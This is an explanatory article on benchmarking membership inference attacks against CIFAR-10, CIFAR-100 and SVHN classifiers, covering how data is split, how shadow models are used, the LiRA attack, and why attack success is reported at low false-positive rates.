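# Membership inference on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN: the benchmark setup and how architecture and training recipe change its results

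## What a membership inference test measures

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried out the first such attacks on classifiers, models that sort their inputs into classes. They give the example of a clinic that trains a model only on patients with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis. Membership inference has since become the usual way to audit a model for privacy. Developers attack their own model and take the attack's success as a measure of how much the model leaks about its training data. Researchers who do this with image classifiers mostly use public collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, less often,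 SVHN.

### The membership game

The test has the form of a game, an idea borrowed from cryptography, between a challenger who trains a model and an attacker who guesses. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out roughly like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some larger source of data and trains a classifier, the target model, on it.
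2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks an image from the training set (a member). On tails, the challenger picks a fresh image from the same source that is not in the training set (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the image with its true label. The attacker may query the target model and may draw more data from the source.
4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

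*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) used an earlier version of the test that deliberately left out the rule that non-members must come from outside the training set. It drew the comparison images from the whole source, so that an attacker could gain nothing from knowing which points were likely to land in a training set. The two versions hardly differ when the population is huge. But if half the images in a pool of 50,000 are members, then on average half the comparison images drawn from the whole pool would also be members, so a benchmark needs the stricter rule.

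The simplest measure of success is the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this is the balanced accuracy, and random guessing scores 50%. Yeom and colleagues rescale it to the membership advantage, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1.

The meaning of the result also depends on what the challenger holds fixed. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) separates a game averaged over many models and records from games about one fixed model or one fixed record, and notes that practical audits of a released model use the fixed-model game. In *SoK*, a survey of such games, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) also distinguish games by how the challenge record is chosen. A game with a randomly drawn record measures the risk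 to an average record, while a game that lets the attacker choose measures the worst case, because the attacker will pick an outlier that the model would be unlikely to classify correctly without having trained on it. The usual CIFAR test draws its images at random, so its average is a poor measure of the risk to the few most vulnerable images.

### Loss, confidence and overfitting

A CIFAR-10 classifier takes an image and returns ten probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. The probability on the true class is the model's confidence on that image. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of this confidence. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a confidence of 0.01 gives 4.6.

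The training algorithm goes through the training set in small batches. For each batch, it computes how the loss on those images would change with each of the model's weights, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After a hundred passes through the data, each member has been used in a hundred updates that push the model toward predicting its label. The loss on a non-member, which was used in none of the updates, falls only as far as the patterns learned from other images carry over to it, so members tend to end up with lower loss.

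A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on fresh data. One common measure of this is the generalisation gap, training accuracy minus test accuracy, and Yeom and colleagues proved a direct link between such gaps and leakage. If the loss never exceeds a bound B and the attacker answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, the attacker's advantage is exactly the average loss on fresh data minus the average loss on training data, divided by B. If the loss is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 for a correctly classified one, the attack becomes "call an image a member if the model classifies it correctly", and its advantage equals the generalisation gap. A gap of 8 percentage points therefore lets any attacker reach a balanced accuracy of 54% with this rule. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, tested the rule on a CIFAR-10 residual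 network with 99.43% training and 93.89% test accuracy. It scored 52.56%, close to the 52.8% that the formula gives.

An attacker who sees a model's loss on an image has much more information than one who only checks whether the predicted label is correct, because accuracy ignores how confident a correct answer is. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained ResNet-18 models (residual networks of 18 layers) on CIFAR-10 and reached 99.94% accuracy on members and 93.63% on test images, a gap of about six points. The mean loss was 0.0032 on members and 0.2272 on test images, which is 71 times as high (they call this figure the loss ratio). These losses correspond to an average confidence in the correct label of about 99.7% on members and 80% on test images (as geometric means).

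Overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for leakage. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a training algorithm that adds examples generated with a secret key to the training set. The resulting network generalises well and behaves normally on ordinary pictures, but anyone who holds the key can query it to determine membership almost exactly. Although this requires a malicious trainer, it shows that a small generalisation gap cannot by itself prove a model safe.

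### The three datasets

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by labelling parts of the 80 million tiny images dataset, a much larger collection from the web. The figures for both come from Krizhevsky's official download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, none of which overlap. Pickup trucks, which could count as either automobiles or trucks, are in neither class. CIFAR-100 has finer classes (beaver, dolphin, otter), grouped into 20 superclasses such as aquatic mammals.

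Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced SVHN (Street View House Numbers) in the 2011 paper *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They ran a detector over Google Street View photographs to find house-number signs, then paid online workers to screen and transcribe the results. The version that resembles CIFAR contains single digits, cropped and resized.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
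|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 32×32, colour | 32×32, colour | 32×32, colour |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 10 digits |
| Images per class | 6,000 | 600 | unequal |
| Official training set | 50,000 | 50,000 | 73,257 |
| Official test set | 10,000 | 10,000 | 26,032 |
| Additional images | none | none | 531,131 ("extra") |

The SVHN classes are unequal in size because some digits appear in house numbers more often than others. The extra set is larger than everything else in the table combined. To collect so many digits, Netzer and colleagues raised the detector's threshold so that it kept only the signs it scored highly. This raised precision fivefold but roughly halved the number of true signs the detector found. The remaining digits are easier to read, so a classifier will tend to have a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. Carelessly mixing the extra set with the official training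 set can therefore make an easy picture look like a member.

These image datasets are not an obvious subject for privacy research, since nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a particular photo of a frog was in a training set. Carlini and colleagues concede that CIFAR-10 is not sensitive but defend it as a baseline for how machine learning models behave in general. Shokri and colleagues also attacked models trained on Texas hospital records, where membership matters, but they did so through a commercial service that hid the model's design. They ran their CIFAR models on their own machines, so they could vary the settings and see how the attack changed.

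The amount of computation matters at least as much. A CIFAR image is 3,072 numbers, and the whole dataset is a download of about 160 megabytes. Strong attacks need many shadow models, which the attacker trains on known data to learn how models respond to members and non-members. Shokri and colleagues trained 100 of them for the CIFAR datasets, and Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 for every configuration they tested. Most university groups would not have the computing power to train that many models on large photographs.

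The datasets are familiar, so a reader can easily judge a target model by its test accuracy. Shokri and colleagues' largest CIFAR target models classified 60% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and they described these models as heavily overfitted. A decade later, Jebreel and Sánchez's unmodified baselines reached 93.63% and 69.30%. High leakage from the 2016 models is therefore weak evidence about how much a competently trained classifier would leak today.

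The CIFAR images may not all be non-sensitive. According to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry, images gathered from the web may accidentally include sensitive material, and the parent Tiny Images collection has been retracted for this reason. CIFAR-100 also has classes for babies, boys, girls, men and women.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most membership inference attacks compute a score for each image, higher when membership looks more likely, and compare it with a threshold. The simplest attack, which Carlini and colleagues credit to Yeom and colleagues, uses the negative loss as the score and a single threshold for all images, so it labels an image a member if the loss is low enough. It needs no shadow models.

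Each threshold gives the attack a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it correctly calls members, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of non-members the attack correctly calls non-members, (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, and membership advantage is TPR − FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and random guessing gives the diagonal line where the two are equal. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so an AUC of 50% means chance.

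These summaries can rank an attack that makes many false accusations above one that makes few. On a test with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, suppose one attack flags 20,000 members and 15,000 non-members. Its TPR is 80%, its FPR is 60% and its balanced accuracy is 60%. Another attack flags only 2,500 members and 25 non-members, for a TPR of 10%, an FPR of 0.1% and a balanced accuracy of just under 55%. The first attack has the higher balanced accuracy, but 43% of its accusations are false, against 1% for the second, so the second attack poses a real privacy risk to the people it flags.

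Early papers often reported precision, the share of flagged images that really are members, together with recall, another name for the TPR. These measures also don't show the FPR directly. On CIFAR-10, Shokri and colleagues reported a median precision across classes of 0.71 for their largest training set, with recall close to 1. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this implies an FPR of about 41%. Precision also depends on the ratio of members to non-members in the test. Rezaei and Liu changed only this ratio while running one attack on a CIFAR-100 residual network. Precision was 87% at five to one, 58% at one to one and 21% at one to five, while the FPR stayed between 64% and 65%. The official CIFAR split is five to one, which gives an attack higher precision than a balanced test would.

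### Why success is reported at low false-positive rates

Carlini and colleagues provided the example that did most to change how researchers report attack results. They trained a residual network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, kept another 25,000 as non-members, and used standard precautions against overfitting: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random alterations of the training images, and early stopping. The network reached 92% test accuracy, with a gap of 8 points between training and test accuracy. The loss-threshold attack then scored a balanced accuracy of 60%, which looks worrying at first and is six points higher than the label-checking rule would score with that gap.

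Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right on 48%, slightly worse than random guessing. In a pool of 50,000 images, that is about 240 out of 500. Among the 1% with the highest loss, the attack labelled every image a non-member and was right every time.

The attack identifies non-members better than members because a good classifier gives easy pictures almost no loss whether or not it trained on them. The lowest losses therefore belong to a mix of members and non-members. A very high loss is stronger evidence that a picture is a non-member, because training would normally have lowered it. The attack's 60% score comes from recognising non-members, which doesn't violate anyone's privacy. Its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%.

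Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first can expose anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, alongside the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On linear axes, the region below 1% FPR is only a thin strip at the left edge.

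The pattern holds on newer models. Jebreel and Sánchez included an attack with one global threshold in their 2026 comparison. On their baseline CIFAR-10 models, it had an AUC of 60% but a TPR of 0.097% at 0.1% FPR, where random guessing would give 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, the AUC rose to 70% and the TPR was still only 0.098%. LiRA is an attack that uses shadow models to compare the model's confidence on each image with the confidence expected for that image. Its offline form, which takes less compute, had a lower AUC than the global threshold on CIFAR-10, at 56%, but found 3.3% of members at the same FPR, more than thirty times as many.

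Salem and colleagues acknowledge that an average can miss the risk to individuals, but they build their survey on advantage because it is easy to interpret and connects directly to differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee against this kind of leakage. The advantage computed when members and non-members are equally likely also bounds the advantage at any other share of members. These are good reasons to use advantage in proofs, but they seem weaker for an empirical audit, since the average advantage can be small even when a few people are completely exposed. Recent benchmark papers mostly side with Carlini and colleagues. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), for instance, reports the TPR at FPRs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A TPR of 3% at an FPR of 0.1% is thirty times what guessing would achieve, though it looks tiny to anyone used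 to accuracies. The lowest FPR a test can measure depends on how many non-members it includes.

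## Dividing the images into members and non-members

In a test with 1,000 non-members, one false positive is already an FPR of 0.1%, so the tester wants as many non-members as possible. But training the target and shadow models also takes images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have only 60,000 images each, so any way of dividing them is a compromise between these uses.

### Small target sets with separate shadow data

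Shokri and colleagues drew two disjoint random sets of equal size for the target model. The target trained on one set (the members), and the other supplied the non-members. Each shadow model got its own pair of sets, drawn from the remaining images, though shadow models could share images. On CIFAR-10, the target trained on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. The largest size these rules allow is 15,000, because the target's two sets and a shadow model's two sets then use all 60,000 images. At that size, all the shadow models draw on the same 30,000 images and differ only in which half they train on.

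The CIFAR-100 training sets had 4,600, 10,520, 19,920 and 29,540 images. The two largest break the rules because even four sets of 19,920 would take 79,680 images, and CIFAR-100 has only 60,000. Shokri and colleagues also give a weaker condition, that the target and shadow models must not share training images. Two sets of 29,540 meet it, but then at least 97% of each shadow model's training images must be the target's non-members. Anyone who reruns the largest setting has to choose which rule to keep.

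Small training sets also make the target model overfit. A network can easily memorise 2,500 images, but 250 per class don't vary enough for it to learn to classify new ones well. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 2,500 to 15,000 images, the median precision of Shokri and colleagues' attack fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

*Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (Bentley, Gibney and colleagues, 2020) compared the shadow-model attack with the label-checking rule on the same four CIFAR-10 sizes, using ten shadow models trained on separate data. With 10,000 training images, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 74.6% and the shadow-model attack 79.3%. The rule's score implies a generalisation gap of 49 points. Because the rule also found essentially every member, the network must have classified nearly all its training images correctly but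 only about 51% of fresh ones. Label checking alone therefore achieved most of the shadow-model attack's success. A reader can recognise this problem in other papers by low test accuracy, high attack accuracy, and an elaborate attack that barely beats label checking.

Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used only one shadow model in *ML-Leaks*. They split each dataset into quarters: one to train the target, one for its non-members, one to train the shadow model and one for the shadow model's non-members. If all 60,000 CIFAR images go into the split, each quarter has 15,000. On CIFAR-100 the attack had a precision and recall of 0.95, as good as their rerun of Shokri and colleagues' attack with ten shadow models. However, the target classified only 22% of test images correctly. One shadow model is enough to learn such a large difference between members and non-members, but this is weak evidence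 that one would be enough against a well-trained target.

Researchers still train the target and the attacker's models on disjoint data, now with larger training sets. In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) trained their CIFAR targets on 25,000 of the official training images and the attacker's models on the other 25,000. They tested the attack on only 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so their TPR at 0.1% FPR depends on a single false positive. For SVHN, their appendix gives 5,000 images for the target and 5,000 for the attacker, while the main text gives 2,000 for the target. Either figure is less than 7% of the official SVHN training set, so the target probably overfits more than one trained on the whole set would.

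Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, also keep the attacker's data separate from the target's. They train five shadow models, each on a random 80% of the attacker's training portion. No shadow model trains on an image under test, so all five are OUT models for every such image.

### The half split

LiRA in its full form needs IN models as well, and many of them for every image. Carlini and colleagues get them by letting the target and the shadow models share one pool of images. For CIFAR-10 the procedure is roughly this:

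1. Take a pool of 50,000 images and plan 256 models.
2. For each image, choose 128 of the 256 models at random and add the image to their training sets.
3. Train all the models. Each one trains on about 25,000 images.
4. Pick one model as the target. The images it trained on are the members, and the other 25,000 or so are the non-members. The remaining models are the shadow models.

In a toy version with six images and four models, each image goes to two models. There are six ways to choose two models out of four, so every image can have a different pair.

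| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | IN | IN | OUT | OUT |
| B | IN | OUT | IN | OUT |
| C | IN | OUT | OUT | IN |
| D | OUT | IN | IN | OUT |
| E | OUT | IN | OUT | IN |
| F | OUT | OUT | IN | IN |

Each column has three INs, so each model trains on half the images. Suppose model 4 is the target. Its members are C, E and F, and its non-members are A, B and D. To judge image C, the attacker compares model 4's confidence on C with that of model 1, which trained on C, and with that of models 2 and 3, which did not. For image A, models 1 and 2 are the IN models and model 3 is the OUT model. The attacker uses the same three shadow models for all six images. This reuse makes the method practical for large datasets, since 256 training runs cover 50,000 images, while training a separate set of models for each image would take millions of runs.

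Any of the four models could have been the target. In their 2026 evaluation, Jebreel and Sánchez let each of their 256 models be the target once. Doing the same in the toy example gives 24 guesses from four trained models, 12 on members and 12 on non-members. The guesses aren't independent, since the same four models produce all of them, but they show how much the result varies from one target to another.

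The number of IN models in the table also reveals membership. With model 4 as the target, every member has one IN model among the remaining three, while every non-member has two. In the full-sized version, members have 127 and non-members 128. An attack given these counts could classify every image correctly without querying the target. LiRA uses only the confidences, so the counts don't affect it, but a learned attack that takes the number of IN models as an input could learn to rely on that number.

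In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) toss a coin for every image and every model instead of fixing exact counts. With 256 models, an image has 128 IN models on average, give or take about eight. With four models, one image in eight would have either no IN model or no OUT model, so coin tosses suit only runs with many models.

### Attacking public models

In all these protocols the testers train their own target, which might by accident leak unusually much or little. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues also attacked public CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained on all 50,000 official training images, which leaves only the 10,000 official test images as non-members. They trained 256 shadow models with the same code, each on 50,000 images drawn at random from the full 60,000. On average, each image is in five-sixths of these training sets, so it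 has about 213 IN models and 43 OUT models.

The attack found about 5% of a public ResNet-34's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the leakage was not limited to models trained for the study. This design gives a rougher estimate of how models behave on an image they were not trained on, because the estimate comes from 43 models instead of 128.

The protocols also differ in how finely they can measure the FPR:

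| CIFAR protocol | Members tested | Non-members tested | Shadow training data | FPR from one false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 to 15,000 | same number | separate from the target's | 0.04% to 0.007% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | separate, 25,000 images | 0.1% |
| Half split | 25,000 | 25,000 | half of the same 50,000 | 0.004% |
| Public models | 50,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 of the same 60,000 | 0.01% |

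Some papers report a TPR at an FPR of 0.001%. For a single target under the half split, 0.001% of the non-members is a quarter of one image, so in practice the reported TPR is the share of members found with no false positives.

### Does it matter if shadow and target data overlap?

In the half split, a shadow model shares about half its training images with the target. A real attacker would rarely have data that overlaps so much with the target's training set, and Shokri and colleagues expected overlap to make an attack stronger. Carlini and colleagues call the overlap a strong assumption, which they make mainly because the datasets are small.

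They tested it on CINIC-10, a larger dataset that combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The target and 128 OUT models each trained on 50,000 images. In one version, the attacker drew the shadow sets from the whole of CINIC-10, including the target's training images. In another, the attacker drew them only from images the target had not trained on. The attack did equally well in both versions. (It did find fewer members at low FPRs when the shadow data came from a different distribution.)

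This is good evidence that LiRA's success doesn't depend on overlap, though it isn't quite conclusive for CIFAR. A random 50,000 out of 270,000 images includes only about 19% of the target's training set, compared with around 50% in the half split, and the experiment used only OUT models. Still, if shared images helped the attacker much, some of that benefit should have appeared at 19%, so the half split probably overstates leakage only slightly, if at all.

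### Near-duplicate images

Some CIFAR images are almost copies of others. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by hand. They counted exact copies, differently processed versions of one photograph, and pictures so alike that it takes a second look to see the difference.

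| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| ResNet-110 error on test images duplicated in training | 0% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-110 error on the whole test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |

A non-member with a near-copy among the members tends to look like a member. This matters most for attacks on public models, where the official test images are the only non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack may wrongly flag only ten of them. If even a few dozen of the 891 CIFAR-100 test images with near-copies in the training set score near the top, the tester has to set a stricter threshold, and the TPR falls. It is also debatable whether flagging such an image is a mistake, since the model trained on nearly the same picture.

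Duplicates also affect the shadow models. In the half split, about half of an image's OUT models have trained on its near-copy. Their confidence on the image resembles that of IN models, so the attack has more trouble telling the two groups apart, and the image can seem safer than it would be without the near-copy.

Barz and Denzler released corrected test sets, called ciFAIR, that replace the duplicates with new pictures. These help when the non-members come from the test set, but not with a half split of the official training images, because Barz and Denzler did not look for duplicates within the training set. There seem to be many, since Carlini, Papernot and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicated images from CIFAR-10 for one of their experiments. A tester who uses the half split should search all the training images for duplicates before dividing them.

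### Members and non-members from different sources

If the members and non-members differ in some way besides membership, an attack can separate them without detecting membership. On SVHN, if a tester trains on the official training set and takes non-members from the easier "extra" set, a loss-threshold attack may do worse than chance. If the tester instead trains on extra images and takes non-members from the official test set, the same attack will appear to work well even if the model has memorised nothing.

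A simple way to check the split is to run the attack on a model trained on neither group. The attack's AUC should be close to 50%, and any other result comes from a difference between the groups. Drawing both groups at random from one pool avoids this problem. Half of SVHN's official training set would give about 36,600 members, and the other half would give as many non-members.

A few unusual images among the members cause a different problem, because the model actually leaks more about them. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 ImageNet pictures from CINIC-10 to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the gap between the IN and OUT models' confidences on each one. The gap was larger than for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and larger still for CIFAR-10 test images that they added with random labels. A high TPR on a mixed training set may therefore come mostly from these unusual images.

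### Choosing a checkpoint on the evaluation images

Many training scripts save a copy of the network (a checkpoint) after each pass through the data and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out images. If those images are also the non-members in the membership test, the chosen checkpoint will do slightly better on them than on fresh images, which makes the generalisation gap and the leakage look smaller than they are. The bias should be slight with 25,000 non-members, since the sampling error at 93% accuracy is only about 0.16 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 points with 1,000 non-members.

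The choice of checkpoint can matter more than this bias suggests. Chen and colleagues logged a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-100. Between epochs 110 and 200, test accuracy rose only from 61.64% to 62.34%, and the generalisation gap was near 37.5 points at both epochs. But the mean training loss fell from 0.054 to 0.0054 while the test loss hardly changed, so the ratio of test loss to training loss rose from about 32 to about 312. A handful of held-out images could decide which of these two very different models the tester attacks.

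Choosing the checkpoint on images that are neither members nor non-members avoids this problem. If members and non-members each make up half of the 50,000 official training images, the 10,000 official test images are free for this. If the pool includes all 60,000 images, the tester can set some aside at random with little effect on the attack's results. When Carlini, Papernot and colleagues removed 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10's training set, the attack's ROC curve barely changed.

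## Training shadow models and scoring each image

After dividing the images, the tester trains the shadow models, normally with the same code as the target, and runs every image under test through all of them. Each image then has one output from the target and up to a few hundred from shadow models whose training sets the tester knows. An attack combines these outputs into a single membership score for each image. The share of members found at a 0.1% FPR can range from zero to more than a quarter, depending on the scoring method.

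### A classifier trained on shadow outputs

Shokri and colleagues treated the scoring as one more classification task. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, the attack goes roughly like this:

1. Train shadow models on random subsets of the attacker's data.
2. Run each shadow model on images it trained on and on images it did not. Record its outputs for all the classes, the image's true class, and whether the image was a member.
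3. Train a second neural network, the attack classifier, to predict membership from the outputs and the true class.
4. Give the attack classifier the target's outputs on the image under test, and use its prediction as the score.

On CIFAR-10, the attack classifier receives a network's ten outputs and the image's class label, but not the image. It can learn that networks are usually more confident about cats they trained on than about other cats. But almost any good network is 99.9% confident about a plain photo of a cat, even without training on it, while a strange photo may get that confidence only from a network that trained on it. If the outputs for the two photos are the same, the attack classifier has to give them the same score.

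That hardly weakened the attack against the heavily overfitted models of 2016, but it weakens it a lot against better models. Carlini and colleagues reran the attack with 256 shadow models and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, identified only 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100. Its balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.6%, barely higher than the 59.4% achieved with a single loss threshold.

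Two later refinements did no better in the same tests. Song and Mittal's attack fits separate member and non-member distributions for each class, using a modified entropy in place of the loss, and identified 0.1% of CIFAR-10 members. Jayaraman and colleagues' attack repeatedly adds random noise to the image and measures how the loss changes, but it identified no members even with 100 queries per image.

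### Calibrating the score for each image

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to see how much images differ. They plotted the losses on individual images separately for models trained on the image (IN) and models that weren't (OUT). Some images had a low loss on every model, some had a high loss on OUT models and a very low one on IN models, and some were hard to fit even for IN models, so no single loss threshold can suit them all.

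The shadow models can supply a threshold for each image. In a 2019 attack, Sablayrolles and colleagues averaged an image's loss over its IN models and over its OUT models, and put the threshold near the midpoint. If the averages are 0.1 for IN models and 0.9 for OUT models, the threshold is 0.5, and a target loss of 0.3 suggests that the image is a member. For an easy image with averages of 0.01 and 0.02, the threshold is 0.015, and the same loss suggests that the image is not a member. Watson and colleagues' 2021 variant takes less compute because it needs only OUT models. It measures how far the target's loss falls below their average loss.

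Both attacks have a lower balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the single loss threshold, but at a low FPR they find 1.7% and 1.3% of members, while the threshold finds none. In Carlini and colleagues' implementation, the attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about the 10% of images that lie farthest from their nearest neighbour in the network's internal features. It finds more members (2.2%), but its balanced accuracy of 53.5% is the lowest in the comparison.

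These attacks use only part of the information the shadow models provide. The first two use averages and ignore how much an image's loss varies from one shadow model to the next. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) uses all the OUT losses and sets each image's threshold so that a chosen share of them falls below it. With N shadow models, this exact test cannot target an FPR below 1/N, so an FPR of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 models. Long and colleagues avoid this limit by fitting a flexible curve to the losses, but such curves behave erratically beyond the range of the observed losses.

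### The likelihood ratio attack

LiRA gets better results with fewer models by assuming a shape for the two distributions. Carlini and colleagues start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Under this lemma, the best way to decide between two hypotheses at any fixed false-positive rate is to divide the probability of the evidence under one by its probability under the other, then apply a threshold to the ratio. Ideally the evidence would be the entire target model, but nobody can compute the probability of a particular set of network weights. LiRA therefore uses only the model's confidence p in the image's true class.

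The online version of the attack has three steps for each image:

1. Transform every confidence with φ(p) = log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm.
2. Compute the mean and variance of φ over the IN models, and again over the OUT models. These four numbers define two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.
3. Transform the target's own confidence, read off the height of each Gaussian at that value, and divide the IN height by the OUT height. The result is the likelihood ratio, and a high ratio points to membership.

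The transform is used to make the confidences approximately Gaussian. Raw confidences are far from Gaussian because they cluster just below 1 for easy images and near 0 for hard ones, and the cross-entropy loss isn't Gaussian either. The transform also spreads out the confidences that matter most. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 4.6, 0.999 becomes 6.9 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2.

The calculation below uses two made-up images on which the target model has the same confidence. N(5, 1) means a Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 1.

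| | Unusual image | Ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| Target's confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| After the transform | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| IN models | N(5, 1) | N(5, 1) |
| OUT models | N(2, 1.5²) | N(4.8, 1) |
| Height of the IN Gaussian at 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Height of the OUT Gaussian at 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 6 | about 0.9 |

Models that did not train on the unusual image are rarely this confident about it, so the target probably did train on it. If members and non-members are equally common, a ratio of 6 means the image has about an 86% chance of being a member. Nearly every model is this confident about the ordinary image, and its ratio is slightly below 1, which is weak evidence of non-membership.

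In 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence p above roughly 0.99999997 rounds to exactly 1, which makes the transform divide by zero. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong classes instead of computing 1−p. If the attacker can see the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities, they recommend a simpler score, the output for the true class minus the largest output for any other class. The scores they tried all had an AUC between 68% and 72%, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. Checking a new implementation by its AUC could therefore miss an error in the transform.

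### The offline and shared-variance versions

The online attack needs models trained on the image being tested, so a real attacker who receives a new image has to train new models. This hardly matters in a benchmark, because the tester knows all the images beforehand. For attackers who don't, Carlini and colleagues propose an offline version that trains only OUT models, ahead of time. It estimates the probability that a model not trained on the image would give it a confidence at least as high as the target model's. A smaller probability is stronger evidence of membership. In the example, it is about 4% for the unusual image and 58% for the ordinary one.

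The offline score's main weakness is probably that it treats all images as equally worth testing. At a threshold of 0.1%, the unusual image needs a transformed confidence of 6.6, which about 5% of its IN models would reach. The ordinary image needs 7.9, which only about 0.2% of its IN models would reach. Both images are equally likely to cause a false positive, but the test is about 25 times as likely to detect the unusual image when it is a member. The online ratio accounts for this because it rises much higher for images on which IN and OUT models differ.

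A third version helps when there are few shadow models. The attacker still computes the two means separately for each image, but uses one variance for all members and one for all non-members. For example, suppose the unusual image has only two IN models, with transformed confidences of 5.0 and 5.2. The fitted standard deviation is 0.1, so the target's 4.6 lies five standard deviations below the mean, and the likelihood ratio drops from 6 to about 0.0002. The attacker would be almost sure that the image is a non-member, only because two models happened to agree. With a shared standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 5.9.

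### Eight earlier attacks under one setup

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models to test LiRA and eight earlier attacks against target models trained on half the images. The table leaves out the exact test, which cannot reach an FPR this low with 256 models.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
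| Single loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 76.9% |
| Song and Mittal | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% | 77.3% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| Watson and colleagues | 1.3% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 70.1% |
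| LiRA (online) | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

The three older attacks that find more than 2% of members on either dataset all adjust for the individual image, but their balanced accuracy is among the worst in the table. LiRA leads on both measures. On CIFAR-10, its balanced accuracy is only about four percentage points above the next best, but it finds almost four times as many members as the runner-up on that measure. Its lead is larger still at an FPR of 0.001%, where it finds 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100. No other attack that could run at this level finds more than 0.1% on CIFAR-10 or 0.9% on CIFAR-100.

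Jebreel and Sánchez reproduced the online figures reasonably well in 2026. With 256 shadow models and newly trained baseline targets, they measured a TPR of 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 15.8% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is lower than the earlier one, but their target model also had a higher test accuracy, 69% against 60%.

In 2021, the offline attack's TPR was at most 20% below that of the online attack with the same number of shadow models. In the 2026 tests it was more than 60% below, at 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 6.0% on CIFAR-100. The reason for the larger gap is unclear, since the 2026 baselines were meant to follow the 2021 setup. A tester who runs only the offline attack therefore can't assume that the online attack would have a similar TPR.

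### What each part of LiRA contributes

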